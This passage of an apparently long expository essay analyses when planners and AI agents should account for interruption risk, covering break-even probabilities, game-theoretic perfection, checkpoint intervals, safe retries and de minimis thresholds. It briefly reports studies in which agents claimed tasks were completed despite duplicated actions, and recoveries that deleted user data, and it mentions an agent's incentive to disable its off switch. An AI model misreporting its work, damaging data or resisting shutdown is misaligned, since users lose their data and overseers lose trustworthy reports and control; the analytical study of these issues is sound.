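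A difference in the chance of interruption matters less when one option does far more damage if interrupted. Suppose copying a record first takes so long that it doubles the chance of an interruption. Deleting first is then worth 100 − 10,100p and copying first is worth 99 − 198p, where p is the probability of an interruption when deleting first. The break-even value of p moves only from 1 in 10,001 to 1 in 9,902. An engineer who knows the damage roughly can therefore ignore the difference in duration here, although it decides the choice in the log example.

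### When the agent can change the probability

Some actions are worth taking only because they make an interruption less likely. An agent might check the free memory before a large installation, or move a job off an unreliable connection. Lowering the interruption probability by an amount δ, with everything else unchanged, is worth

δ × (V − W).

A planner that ignores the possibility of interruption gives every such precaution a value of zero, so it will skip any precaution that takes any time or resources, however large p is. On the Bayesian network task, such a planner would not have treated the risk of a crash as a reason to avoid the memory-intensive installation.

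The value of a precaution also depends on what else the agent does. For an agent that deletes records first, V − W is 10,100, so halving a one-in-a-thousand interruption probability is worth about 5 points per move. For an agent that copies first, half-done work is harmless, so V − W is only 99 and the same precaution is worth about 0.05 points per move.

A planner that ignores possible interruptions, including shutdown, will not spend effort on disabling its off switch or checking memory. Its builders may be glad that it leaves the off switch alone but wish that it checked memory.

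An agent can also change p without meaning to. If OpenClaw had been sorting Summer Yue's email as she wanted, she would presumably have let it run. When a person is watching, the probability of a shutdown depends on which option the agent takes, and the options most likely to cause a shutdown may be those for which the agent's estimate of V is wrong. A crash rate from the agent's log would be a poor estimate of that probability.

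### Ties

If the completion values are equal, EV(A) − EV(B) reduces to p(W_A − W_B). The break-even probability is then zero, and any positive p decides the choice. Suppose an agent has to write two independent reports, one worth 60 points and the other 40. If it finishes both, it gets 100 points in either order. If it is interrupted between them, it has only the report it wrote first. It should therefore write the more valuable report first, even if the probability of an interruption is one in a billion.

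Game theory has a well-known use for such tiny probabilities. In the game below, one player chooses a row and the other chooses a column. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Down | 0, 2 | 2, 2 |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player can do better by changing only their own choice. This game has two equilibria in which each player makes a definite choice, Up with Left and Down with Right. Down with Right looks better because both players receive 2, but when the other player chooses Right, the row player receives 2 from either Up or Down.

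Now suppose the column player means to choose Right but chooses Left by mistake with a small probability ε. For the row player, Up is worth (1 − ε) × 2 + ε × 1 = 2 − ε, and Down is worth (1 − ε) × 2 + ε × 0 = 2 − 2ε. Up is better by ε, however small ε is. The game is symmetrical, so the column player has the same reason to move from Right to Left. If the column player instead means to choose Left and chooses Right by mistake with probability ε, Up is better by 1 − ε, so a small chance of a mistake does not change the row player's choice.

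Only Up with Left is therefore a *perfect* equilibrium, as *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games* (Selten, 1975) defines the term. The definition uses altered versions of the game in which players make every possible move with at least some small probability. An equilibrium is perfect if it is the limit of equilibria of these altered games as the minimum probabilities shrink towards zero. The concept is usually called trembling-hand perfection because the unintended moves are treated as slips of the hand.

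In this game, allowing for slips leaves both players with 1 instead of 2, because each one's caution changes what the other should do. For a single agent, taking account of a possible crash cannot lower expected value if the agent's estimate of the crash's probability is right, setting aside the computation required.

Selten wanted to exclude equilibria that prescribe unreasonable behaviour in parts of a game that the players never reach. His earlier definition had allowed some of these, so he introduced a stricter one and proved that every finite game in which the players forget nothing has an equilibrium that meets it. A similar difficulty arises in planning. If a planner assigns an interruption zero probability, the part of its plan that deals with restarting is never reached. A plan to check for the earlier request before resending it then has the same value as a plan to resend it blindly,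 so the planner has no reason to choose the safer one. A builder who leaves interruption out of the comparison between actions may therefore still have to specify what the agent does after one.

Game theorists disagree about whether players should also allow for their own future slips. In Eric van Damme's quasi-perfect equilibrium, players allow for other people's mistakes but assume that they will make none themselves from now on. This is close to the assumption of action omnipotence. Suppose a player can take ten dollars now or wait and take the same ten dollars at the next move. A player who expects not to slip is indifferent, though taking the money now is safer. Blume and Meier (2019), in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, point out that quasi-perfect equilibria can include weakly dominated choices when each of a player's moves is treated as a separate agent's choice. A choice is weakly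 dominated if some alternative is never worse and sometimes better. They also note that Selten's concept can allow strategies that are weakly dominated as complete plans, and they propose a refinement that avoids both faults.

A planner can use dominance to break such ties if it can rank the interrupted values, even if it doesn't know p. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, imagine a risk analyst who ranks two paints for a playground by their health risks alone. One paint might cause cancer in children with a very rare condition, and the other is not carcinogenic. If the analyst ignores the tiny risk, the paints rank as equal, although the second is at least as good in every case and better if a child with the condition comes to play. Lundgren and Stefánsson argue against rules for ignoring small risks, but the same reasoning applies to a planner that has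 left the risk out of its model. The planner can avoid the mistake by choosing the option with the better interrupted value whenever two options have the same completion value and the same exposure.

Exact ties are less common than near-ties. If one option is better by a hundredth of a point on completion and the other is better by 10,000 points on interruption, the break-even probability is about one in a million. A planner that can estimate V to within a hundredth of a point at best should probably treat the two options as tied.

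### The cost of thinking about interruption

Even when an interruption could change the choice, leaving it out of the model may be reasonable, because including it requires the agent to compute additional outcomes and somebody to estimate their values. Herbert Simon made the general point in 1955, when he sought a theory of rational behaviour compatible with the information and computing capacity that organisms have (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*).

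On this view, a planner should leave interruption out when the effort of modelling it outweighs the expected loss from ignoring it. At an interruption probability of one in a thousand, the planner that deletes records first loses 9 points per move, so modelling the interruption is worthwhile if the effort is equivalent to less than 9 points. At one in 9,000, the loss is only 0.11 points, and a planner might reasonably leave interruption out, although deleting first is still the wrong choice.

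*Why De Minimis?* (Adler 2007) examines this argument in government risk regulation. American agencies use many *de minimis* tests, which make a decision depend on whether some probability is below a low threshold, such as a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of cancer. Adler finds no good justification for these tests if the people applying them are fully rational, but he thinks some could be justified for people with limited time and ability because they make decisions easier. A regulator who drops the unlikely outcomes and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1 has fewer cases to calculate.

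Saving effort does not by itself justify ignoring unlikely outcomes, since, as Adler says, a regulator could save even more effort by flipping a coin. Ignoring many unlikely outcomes is also risky, because together they may have a substantial probability and values unlike those of the outcomes that remain. A planner could make this error by leaving out ten kinds of interruption one at a time because each is rare. The p in the break-even test has to be their combined probability.

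The main objection is that a planner seems to need p to find out whether estimating p is worthwhile. In Adler's more precise version, a decision-maker uses full calculation to choose between a full calculation and a shortcut. To value the full calculation, she needs to know which action it would lead her to take, and she can only find this out by doing it. Choosing the method this way therefore takes more work than just doing the full calculation. An adviser with unlimited powers of reasoning could tell her whether to use the shortcut, but she cannot work it out in the adviser's way without doing the work the shortcut was meant to avoid.

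Adler adds that the standard theory of the value of information does not help the decision-maker decide whether to do a demanding calculation. The theory accounts for the cost of experiments and observations, but it requires her to work out the best action for every result she might get, so she would have to do the calculation several times first.

The difficulty also arises outside regulation. Lin, in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, describes how choosing a decision method raises the question of how to make that choice, and so on, and asks what could make it rational to stop. Simple rules of thumb don't automatically avoid this regress. Feeney (2001), in *Simple heuristics*, argues that an agent with several of them can face an endless series of decisions about which to use.

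The planner needs only a bound on p, the probability of interruption, that places it above or below p*, the threshold for switching options. If an upper bound on p is below p*, the interruption cannot change the choice. If a lower bound is above p*, the planner should switch options. In either case, a more exact estimate is useless. For example, an engineer who knows only that a process fails between once in a hundred and once in a thousand runs knows enough to copy records before deleting them.

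*Reasoning, Metareasoning, and Mathematical Truth* (Horvitz and Klein, 1995) describes an earlier system that worked on this principle, called Protos, for urgent medical decisions. Protos computed upper and lower bounds on a probability, gradually narrowed them, and tracked the threshold at which the best treatment would change. It stopped when the net expected value of computation was no longer positive. This value is the expected improvement in the decision from further computation, minus the cost of computing and the loss from delay.

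Protos had to estimate the benefit of further computation, and making that estimate could have started the regress again. Horvitz and Klein say that researchers usually kept such reasoning manageable by looking only a short way ahead, and that a system which reasons in real time needs methods that need little computation or were worked out in advance. These practical compromises do not guarantee that the system stops at the best moment.

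A cruder bound limits the regress more firmly. The expected loss from ignoring interruption is at most p × (W_B − W_A), since this includes all the damage from choosing A if an interruption occurs and leaves out A's advantage on completion. Suppose testing has shown that p is at most one in a million, and the damage is at most 10,000 points. The expected loss is then at most 0.01 points. Further thought about the interruption, including thought about whether to think further, can't be worth more than that. If considering each of these questions would lose the planner more than 0.01 points, it can stop without answering any of them.

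The bounds still need justification. An engineer may be confident that a half-finished copy does no harm, but be unable to say what a half-finished payment could cost. Without a credible limit on the damage, a small p doesn't limit the expected loss, and the engineer faces Adler's problem again in deciding how much work to put into finding a limit.

Lundgren and Stefánsson have a different doubt about saving effort in this way. They argue that whether a risk is small enough to ignore depends on where else people run the same risk. A chemical might pose a negligible risk in each of many towns and yet be almost certain to kill someone in at least one of them. A regulator who takes this into account has to consider the whole population over time, so the threshold no longer saves any work.

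This objection applies less to the break-even test than to a fixed threshold, because the test weighs the damage against the gain. Suppose a system moves a million records, and each move has a one in 100,000 chance of being interrupted. Deleting first will lead to about ten interruptions and lose 100,000 points, but it gains a point on almost every other move, so it comes out roughly 900,000 points ahead of copying first. The right choice for a single move is also right for a million moves if the values of the moves can be added together. They can't be if, for example, losing a tenth record makes a company lose its largest customer, because the interrupted value of a single move then depends on how many others have failed.

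Repetition also reduces the computation needed per decision, because an engineer can work out the break-even probability once for all record moves and build the result into the software. At one interruption in a thousand, deleting first would lose about 90,000 points over ten thousand moves, while following a standing instruction to copy first takes almost no computation. The argument for ignoring small probabilities to save computation is therefore strongest for unusual actions that an agent performs once, where nobody has worked out a rule in advance. The values of those actions when interrupted may also be the hardest to bound.

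## Small risks over many steps

A chance of interruption that hardly matters for one command can be large for a job of several thousand commands. If every step has the same chance p of an interruption, and the steps fail independently of each other, the chance of at least one interruption in n steps is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each step independently has a probability p = 1/10,000 of being interrupted, the chance of at least one interruption is 9.5 per cent over 1,000 steps and 63 per cent over 10,000. The chance is about 63 per cent for any small p when the number of steps, n, is 1/p. Multiplying n by p gives 10 and 100 per cent, which is too high because it counts a run with two interruptions twice. But n × p is never too low, even if the interruptions are not independent, so a planner can use it as a quick upper bound.

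Risk also accumulates across the parts of a system. If a machine has N identical components, its mean time between failures is that of one component divided by N, as *Optimal Checkpointing Period* (2013) notes. By the same rule, an agent that needs 20 services at once, each failing every 1,000 hours on average, will lose one about every 50 hours. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) reports that computers with hundreds of thousands of nodes often run only a few hours between failures. It gives 35 days as the training time for the language model GPT-3. At one failure an hour, that run would be interrupted about 840 times.

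### One long action or many separate decisions

The effect of accumulated risk on a choice depends on whether the steps belong to one action or to separate decisions. Suppose a job has 10,000 steps, with a one-in-10,000 risk of interruption at each, and is worth nothing until the last step is done. The p in the break-even test is then the chance of interruption at any point in the job, which is 63 per cent. A planner that ignores the risk at each step because it is small will overrate the job almost threefold.

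If the decisions are separate, however, and ignoring the chance of interruption is right for each one, it is right for all of them together, even when at least one bad interruption is almost certain. This was the case for the million record moves.

This no longer holds if one loss prevents all later gains. Suppose an agent has a series of tasks and can do each by a quick method, which earns 100 points, or a careful one, which earns 99. A task earns nothing if it is interrupted, and an interruption during the quick method also destroys a database that every later task needs. For a single task, the quick method is better at any p. But over 1,000 tasks with p at 1 in 10,000, an agent that always uses the quick method earns about 95,200 points on average, while one that always uses the careful method earns about 99,000.

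The break-even test still works here if the interrupted value includes the loss of all the remaining tasks, whose expected value is F. The quick method gains 1 point now but risks losing F, so the break-even probability is 1/(1 + F). If p is 1 in 10,000, the agent should use the careful method as long as F is above 9,999 points. Each task is worth about 100 points, so the agent should switch to the quick method for roughly the last hundred tasks. A planner that judged each task in isolation would wrongly choose the quick method for the first nine hundred as well, although p is the same throughout.

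### A constant hazard rate as a discount factor

If an interruption ends all further reward and the hazard rate h is constant, the risk of interruption has the same effect as discounting, which means giving later rewards less weight. The agent gets through t steps with probability (1 − h)^t, so a reward of r after t steps has an expected value of (1 − h)^t × r. A planner that leaves interruptions out of its model but multiplies the value of the future by 1 − h at each step therefore ranks its options exactly as if it had modelled the interruptions.

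This equivalence goes back to the mathematician Lloyd Shapley's *Stochastic Games* (1953). Shapley studied games in which the players' moves determine their payments and the probabilities of the next position, and in which the game has some chance of stopping at every move. That chance keeps the expected total payment finite, even though the game has no fixed length. Shapley observed that if the chance of stopping is always s, the game is equivalent to one that never stops but in which a payment after t moves is multiplied by (1 − s)^t.

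A small hazard rate can reverse a choice between a reward that comes soon and a slightly larger one that comes later. Suppose h is 0.001, and the agent can get 10 points after one step or 10.5 points after 100 steps. The options are worth

0.999 × 10 = 9.99 and 0.999^100 × 10.5 = 9.50.

The early reward is better, but a planner that ignored h would wait for the 10.5 points. The two options have equal expected value when h is about 1 in 2,000. An interruption leaves the agent with nothing in either case, so waiting is riskier only because the agent could be interrupted during the 99 extra steps.

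The equivalence has conditions. If an interruption leaves behind something worth W, the factor applies to r − W, the amount by which the reward exceeds W. If some actions, such as a memory-intensive installation, are more dangerous than others, each action needs its own factor. The hazard rate h must also be known, because uncertainty about it produces a different pattern of discounting.

Many planners already discount later rewards for other reasons, such as keeping the sum of rewards over an endless future finite. A planner with a discount factor of 0.99 gives later rewards as little weight as one that assumes a 1 per cent chance of interruption at every step. If the true hazard rate is 0.001, including it lowers the factor only to about 0.989. This planner would take the early 10 points with or without this change.

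### Planners that cut off unlikely branches

A long plan can also have more branches than a planner has time to work out. If each of 20 steps can go two ways, the plan has more than a million possible histories, most of which may be very unlikely. In the 1990s, researchers built planners that differed in how many of these branches they covered.

Cassandra, the planner built by Pryor and Collins, plans for every possible outcome. When it adds an action with an uncertain result, it copies the goal for each possible result and plans for each copy. It also adds a step where the agent uses what it has learned to choose which branch to follow. Cassandra does not use probabilities. Pryor and Collins conjecture, but do not prove, that its plans always reach the goal if somebody has specified every source of uncertainty and every possible outcome. The planner treats the sources as independent, so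 ten sources with two outcomes each can give it 1,024 combinations to cover.

Cassandra can produce a plan only if the goal is achievable in every contingency, so it cannot plan for an agent that may crash permanently. Pryor and Collins suggest that adding probabilities would let a planner judge which contingencies deserve a branch. Finding out that a branch would hardly change the chance of success might take much less work than building it. But leaving out a branch can remove options. In their example, someone who trusts a forecast of sunshine leaves the umbrella at home and cannot use it when it rains.

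*Epsilon-Safe Planning* (Goldman and Boddy, 1994, put online in 2013) describes a planner that lets the user choose an acceptable probability of failure, ε. The planner builds a tree that branches at each action with an uncertain outcome, and it finds the probability of a branch by multiplying the probabilities of the outcomes along it. It works on the most probable unfinished branch, because finishing that one can add most to the chance of success. Once the finished branches have a total probability of at least 1 − ε, it stops planning and ignores the rest.

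If the probabilities are right, a plan that passes this test reaches the goal with probability at least 1 − ε. The limit applies to the whole plan, so it accounts for the way small risks add up over many steps. With ε at 1 per cent, a plan of 1,000 equally risky steps passes only if each step fails at most about once in 100,000 times. A planner that ignored every risk below one in 10,000 at each step would accept a 1,000-step plan that fails almost 10 per cent of the time.

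The multiplication assumes that an action's outcome depends only on the preconditions written into its description. Goldman and Boddy show how this assumption can fail, using the example of a skier who wants to reach Snowbird and has Park City as a second choice. The chance of a blizzard is 10 per cent. Each road is clear with probability 0.1 in a blizzard and 0.999 otherwise, so each is clear with probability 0.909 overall. The backup plan adds less than 1 percentage point to the chance of success, because a blizzard that closes one road usually closes the other. A planner that treated the roads as independent would calculate a gain of 0.091 × 0.909, or about 8 points, for a total above 99 per cent. With ε at 5 per cent, it would wrongly accept a plan that succeeds only 92 per cent of the time.

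To deal with such cases, Goldman and Boddy's more elaborate planner builds a belief network, a diagram of which uncertain events influence which others, alongside the plan. It can then detect that the backup adds little and search for another, such as flying to Switzerland. For an agent with two servers in the same building, a power cut is like the blizzard because it could disable both. The planner still assumes that the agent observes every outcome correctly.

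Even with the right probabilities, ε measures only how often a plan fails, not how bad the failure is. A plan whose failure is harmless and one whose failure deletes a customer's data can pass the same test. Goldman and Boddy called decision-theoretic planning "in an ideal sense, the Right Thing", but thought that too much work remained before planners could use it.

CIRCA, the Cooperative Intelligent Real-time Control Architecture, ignores more unlikely states when processor time is short. Atkins, Durfee and Shin (2013) tested it on a simulated aircraft in *Plan Development using Local Probabilistic Models*, a paper from 1996. The planner starts from the initial states and repeatedly picks the most probable state it hasn't yet examined. For each one, it works out where the agent's action and outside events could lead. Wherever an event could cause a failure, it adds an action to prevent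 the failure and a deadline for that action. A scheduler then checks whether the processor can meet all the deadlines. If it can't, the planner can raise its probability cutoff, drop more of the unlikely states along with the reactions they require, and try again.

Atkins and colleagues drop unlikely states from planning, such as flying into a tornado. Another example is landing gear that retracts by itself. Including this fault doubles the number of states, and a cutoff above its probability removes the additional ones. CIRCA guarantees that the agent avoids failure in all the states it keeps, provided that its model is accurate. It also has a detector for the dropped states, so that an agent that enters one can make a new plan. The detector uses few resources, but it helps only if the agent has enough time left to replan.

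CIRCA requires its user to account for dependence between events by describing the conditions for each group of events in enough detail to include everything their probabilities depend on. It also underestimates some probabilities, because when it finds another route into a state it has already expanded, it does not pass the extra probability on to the states that follow. Atkins and colleagues point out that this never inflates a probability. The error is therefore cautious when judging whether a plan will reach its goal, but risky when deciding which states to drop, since a state may fall below the cutoff only because the planner has not counted some of the ways to reach it.

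Atkins and colleagues also assume that an action executes properly once the agent has started it, which is close to Pollock's action omnipotence. Their model can therefore represent a tornado, but not a controller that crashes in the middle of a turn.

In *Robust Planning in Uncertain Environments*, Pimentel and Brem (2013) keep unlikely outcomes and weight them by probability. To limit computation, their planner looks only a fixed number of actions ahead. In their test, that number is six, and the planner controls a block-stacking robot for which most kinds of action fail 28 per cent of the time. One plan scores 51 points if all six actions succeed, but the chance of this is only about 14 per cent. A more cautious plan can score at most 43, but needs only two successes to get the most valuable block into place.

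Over 10,000 simulated runs, the ambitious plan averaged 32.1 points and the cautious plan averaged 31.5. The cautious plan's scores also varied less. A planner that ignored failure would still have chosen the ambitious plan, but it would have predicted a lead of 8 points instead of 0.6. A lead that small could easily disappear if failed actions also did some damage.

### Checkpoints

An engineer can save checkpoints, copies of a job's state from which it can restart, to make interruptions less harmful instead of trying to predict them. Without checkpoints, a long job may be unlikely to finish. Suppose interruptions come at a constant rate, on average once every 24 hours, and each one sends the job back to the beginning. A job that needs 24 hours of uninterrupted work then takes about 41 hours on average, and one that needs ten days takes about 60 years.

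Saving also takes time, so an engineer has to choose how often to do it. Young, in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (1974), found the interval that minimises the time lost, and Saxena and colleagues give a short derivation. Let C be the time a checkpoint takes, M the mean time between failures, and T the interval between checkpoints. Between two failures the job saves about M/T checkpoints, which take C × M/T in total. A failure comes on average halfway between two checkpoints and destroys T/2 of work. If recovery takes a fixed time R, the time lost for each failure is

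C × M/T + T/2 + R.

Lengthening the interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The sum is smallest where its derivative, −CM/T² + 1/2, is zero, which gives

T = √(2CM).

If a checkpoint takes 1 minute and failures come every 24 hours on average, T is √(2 × 1 × 1,440), or about 54 minutes. Saving checkpoints and redoing lost work then each take a little under 2 per cent of the time. The ten-day job takes about ten and a half days instead of 60 years, not counting recovery time after each failure.

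The formula requires little knowledge about when failures happen. *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) notes that the average loss is half an interval whatever the distribution of failures. According to *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013), the exact optimum is known only for failures at a constant rate, and Young's formula is an approximation for other cases. An engineer still needs an estimate of M, but the formula uses its square root, so an error in the estimate causes a proportionally smaller error in the interval.

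Sources disagree about how far apart checkpoints should be when errors are detected late. Saxena and colleagues conclude that the interval should be slightly longer than the detection delay. In their example, with a failure every hour and checkpoints that take one second, a two-minute delay moves the best interval from 1.4 minutes to just over 2. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* finds that Young's interval remains valid whatever the delay. The longer interval seems to result from Saxena and colleagues rounding the delay down to a whole number of intervals, so that a two-minute delay counts as zero once the interval exceeds two minutes. Without the rounding, late detection adds the same loss whatever the interval, so it does not change which interval is best. But the system has to keep older checkpoints, because the newest may already contain the error.

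The formula fits a long numerical calculation better than an agent. It assumes that all checkpoints take equally long and that the interval between them is constant. *Dependency-Aware Rollback and Checkpoint-Restart for Distributed Task-Based Runtimes* (2017) explains that neither assumption holds for programs that create their tasks as they run, and a language-model agent is arguably such a program. *DeltaBox* instead takes checkpoints while the agent is idle after an action. It keeps a frozen copy of the process in memory, which can restore the agent in a few milliseconds, and writes a more durable copy in the background in case of a crash. If a checkpoint took 10 milliseconds and failures came once a day, Young's interval would be about 42 seconds, so saving after most actions would be reasonable.

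Checkpoints also affect which option an agent should choose. In the discounting example, the 100-step option was worse because an interruption ended the work for good. If the agent saved its progress at every step and someone always restarted it, it would still get the 10.5 points after a short delay, so waiting would again be the better choice. The discount factor 1 − h should therefore count only interruptions that end the work for good.

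### Repeating an action safely

A checkpoint restores the agent's state, but the outside world may have changed since the checkpoint was saved. If the agent restarts with an unanswered request in its records, it has to decide whether to send the request again. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* proves that checking first cannot always prevent a duplicate. Until a slow request goes through, every check returns the same result as if the request had failed. An agent that always resends failed requests will therefore also resend some slow ones, and those actions will happen twice.

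Waiting longer before resending is safe only if the agent knows the longest possible delay, and few services document it. With an idempotency key, the agent can resend the request without knowing the delay, using the same key each time until it gets an answer.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* reports 25,930 runs with nine models in simulated services. When told to act exactly once, the strongest models duplicated only 0.5 per cent of requests that had succeeded but lost their response. When the request was still in transit, they created a duplicate in 56 per cent of runs. Changing the services so that every write accepted an idempotency key reduced the overall duplicate rate from 28 to 4 per cent. The remaining duplicates came from agents that omitted the key on the first attempt or changed it on the retry. In 90 per cent of runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed,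 so agents' reports are a poor way to find these errors.

Idempotency keys work less well if the restarted agent generates a different request. *ACRFence* notes that older methods of safe replay assume the caller repeats its request exactly.

Duplicates are also only part of the harm. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) studied agents that write blocks of code containing several changes to outside data. When a block fails partway, the agent rewrites it and carries on. In a sample from ten models, the study could determine the outcome of 143 such failures, and 30 of them led to a harmful recovery whose effects remained at the end of the run. After adjusting for how the sample was drawn, it estimates a rate of 24.6 per cent. Two-thirds of the harmful recoveries duplicated something, and the others deleted user data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product.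 A rule that looked for repeated calls found only 41 per cent of all the harm.

These results mean that, for a planner, W includes both the half-finished work and the damage from a bad recovery. An engineer who raises W by adding automatic restarts may therefore gain less than the value of the saved work.

### Repair, replan or abandon

Even a sound checkpoint may be a bad place to resume, because a consistent saved state can contain a plan whose assumptions are out of date (*Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, 2026). Without saved state, a crash in the third of five rounds of refinement would send *NORA*, an autonomous research agent for spatial data, back to the first (*NORA*, 2026). Its design therefore requires saved states. It also requires rules for when they expire, for example after 24 hours.

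An agent that finds its plan broken can patch it, make a new one, or give up the goal. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, derives when each is best. A disruption breaks some of the remaining actions, and every action that depends on a broken one also needs checking. The depth of the damage, d, is the share of the plan that needs checking. The values of repairing and replanning are

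repair: V − Δ(d) − c_R(d) − σ × D_R(d)

replan: V − c_P − σ × D_P.

V is the value of completing the best new plan, and Δ(d) is how much worse the repaired plan is. The work of repair subtracts c_R(d) from the value, and the work of replanning subtracts c_P. D_R(d) and D_P measure how much repair and replanning change the old plan. Each unit of change subtracts a further σ, because people may have approved the old plan or other agents may rely on it. Abandoning has a fixed value, such as the value of handing the goal to a person.

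Repair loses value as damage increases, while the value of replanning stays the same. The best policy is therefore to repair when damage is below some threshold and to replan when it is above, or to abandon the goal if a new plan is not worth making. If σ is high enough, repair is better than replanning at every level of damage. With Tewari's illustrative figures for a plan of 30 actions, the threshold is about 32 per cent damage if changes carry no penalty, and about 65 per cent if σ is 0.25.

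The structure of a plan affects how much of it one broken action damages. If 30 actions form a single chain, each depending on the one before, breaking one at random leaves an average of 15.5 actions to check, or 52 per cent of the plan. If the same actions form three independent chains of ten, the average is 5.5 actions, or 18 per cent. If changes to the plan were free, the average damage would call for replanning with the single chain and repair with the three chains.

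The agent makes this choice after the disruption, so it does not need to know how likely that disruption was, but the chance of further disruptions still matters. Tewari modelled repeated disruptions and found that when they were more frequent, the best policy was usually to accept more damage before revising the plan, because the next disruption would soon spoil a repair. This happened in 22 of 25 sets of parameters, but Tewari does not prove it in general.

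Measuring the damage first is useful only if the damage might lie on either side of the threshold. Similarly, in the break-even test, a better estimate of p is useful only if p might lie on either side of p*. If an agent's disruptions are always severe and replanning is better than giving up, the agent can replan every time without a diagnosis.

Tewari checked the theorems numerically and found that they match the pattern of two published sets of experiments. He fitted no parameters to those experiments, so the theory does not yet give a threshold for any real agent. The theory also assumes that the agent can measure the depth of the damage with some effort. After a crash, an agent with a timed-out payment in its records may be unable to measure the damage, however much effort it makes, until the payment goes through or fails.

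## Rounding small probabilities down to zero

A planner that drops unlikely branches to save time would presumably keep them if it had more time. Some mathematicians and philosophers defend rounding down on principle, even when counting the small probability would take no effort.

### Buffon's threshold

*Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'* (Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca, 2010) translates the 1777 essay in which the French naturalist proposed a threshold for rounding small probabilities down to zero. Buffon looked for a risk that people sensibly disregard, and chose a healthy man's risk of dying within 24 hours. From mortality tables, he calculated that a man of 56 had a 1 in 10,190 chance of dying within the day, which he rounded to 1 in 10,000. Since men of that age do not fear dying before tomorrow, he concluded that people should treat any chance of 1 in 10,000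 or less as zero.

The man's death would interrupt whatever he had decided to do that day, and Buffon considered an objection based on such a case. A careful person who receives a large sum from a friend for safe keeping writes a note of it the same day, as if sudden death were worth considering. Buffon answered that people write such notes out of honesty and to reassure the friend, not because they fear dying. But the note can reassure the friend only if he might need it. The break-even test explains the habit more simply, since the note takes a minute to write and the friend could lose the whole sum without it.

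Buffon sent the argument to the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, who replied in 1762 that it supported a threshold of 1 in 100,000 instead, because the tables include people who are already ill and do fear death. Buffon admitted that a healthy man's odds might be slightly better than 10,000 to 1, but saw little need to go as far as 100,000.

A threshold must also specify a period of time, because a risk of 1 in 10,190 per day comes to about 3.5 per cent over a year, which few people would call negligible. Modern regulators state the period, and some still base their thresholds on everyday risks, as Buffon did. According to Adler, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wants reactor accidents to add no more than 0.1 per cent to people's risk of dying promptly in other accidents, a limit of 1 in 2 million a year. Martin Smith (2024), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, reports the complaint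 that such thresholds are arbitrary, because everyday risks vary between times and places and people do not always ignore them.

Other proposed thresholds are much lower. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, lists a threshold of 1 in 144,768 from the mathematician Condorcet, who compared the daily death risks of men aged 37 and 47. The philosopher Bradley Monton ignores chances below about 1 in 2 quadrillion, close to the chance of 50 tails in a row from a fair coin, but thinks each person may set their own threshold. An old actuarial treatise, *On the value of annuities and reversionary payments, with numerous tables*, calls any such fraction arbitrary, but accepts that people might find it useful to know what risk their own temperament lets them disregard. An agent's builder might instead base the threshold on the agent's own failure rate.

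### Why anyone rounds down

The main argument for rounding down is that maximizing expected value seems to lead to bad choices when a tiny chance comes with a huge payoff. In the St Petersburg game, somebody tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and then pays 2ⁿ dollars, where n is the number of tosses. Each possible length of the game adds (1/2ⁿ) × 2ⁿ = $1 to the expected prize, so the expected prize is infinite, but hardly anyone would pay much to play. Kosonen credits Nicolaus Bernoulli, Daniel's cousin, with first proposing to treat the very unlikely cases as impossible. With Buffon's threshold, only games of up to 13 tosses count, so the game is worth about $13.

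Threats can have the same structure. In Martin Smith's example, a stranger demands his wallet and claims to be able to order a nuclear strike. If the claim has a one-in-a-billion chance of being true, and the strike would kill several billion people, keeping the wallet leads to several deaths in expectation. Assigning the claim a lower probability does not solve the problem, because the stranger can threaten more deaths to make up for it. An agent that reads messages from strangers could face the same kind of threat. If it took every claimed disaster into account, however unlikely, anyone could stop it by inventing a large enough one.

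If an ordinary crash has a probability of 1 in 100,000 and does 10,000 points of damage, it lowers an option's expected value by about 0.1 points. That result doesn't look absurd. Rounding down is attractive in cases where the result does look absurd, so those cases give little reason to apply it to crashes.

### The argument from tolerance

Nicholas Smith (2014), in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?*, gives a more general argument that does not depend on strange threats. Ordinary decision theory already lets an agent ignore outcomes with a probability of zero. Smith argues that making decisions is a practical activity, and that no practical activity demands infinite precision. A carpenter who has to cut a shelf to 80 centimetres, for example, has not failed if it comes out slightly too long. But an agent that had to consider every positive probability, however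 small, would need infinite precision to tell the smallest ones from zero. Smith concludes that each lottery (a set of possible outcomes with their probabilities) must have some threshold above zero, and that a fully rational agent may ignore outcomes less probable than this.

Nicholas Smith concludes that an agent may round small probabilities down to zero, whereas Monton thinks that rationality requires it. As Kosonen explains, Smith does not propose one threshold for every situation, and he allows that the threshold may not apply to lotteries with a finite number of outcomes. His main example is the Pasadena game, which lasts until a coin lands heads and has growing prizes that alternate between gains and losses. The game has infinitely many outcomes, and its expected value depends on the order in which they are added up. If the player ignores the least likely outcomes, only finitely many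 remain, and their total is the same in any order.

The argument shows that there is some threshold below which a planner may ignore outcomes, but not that a chance of one in a million is below a permissible threshold. If an installation can only finish or crash, such a threshold trivially exists, because one lower than both probabilities would do.

The step from tolerating imprecision to ignoring small probabilities is also doubtful. An agent can account for a crash without knowing its probability precisely, by estimating it at one in a million, give or take a factor of ten. The carpenter's tolerance also depends on what the shelf is for. For a decision, the corresponding tolerance would be the number of points the agent can accept losing by choosing slightly wrong. This supports the earlier limit on p times the damage, not a limit on p alone.

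### What exactly the planner rounds

A rule for rounding down has to specify which probabilities the planner compares with the threshold. In the simplest version, which Kosonen calls naive discounting, the planner drops each *outcome* with a probability below the threshold and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. An option worth (1 − p) × V + p × W then counts as V whenever p is below the threshold.

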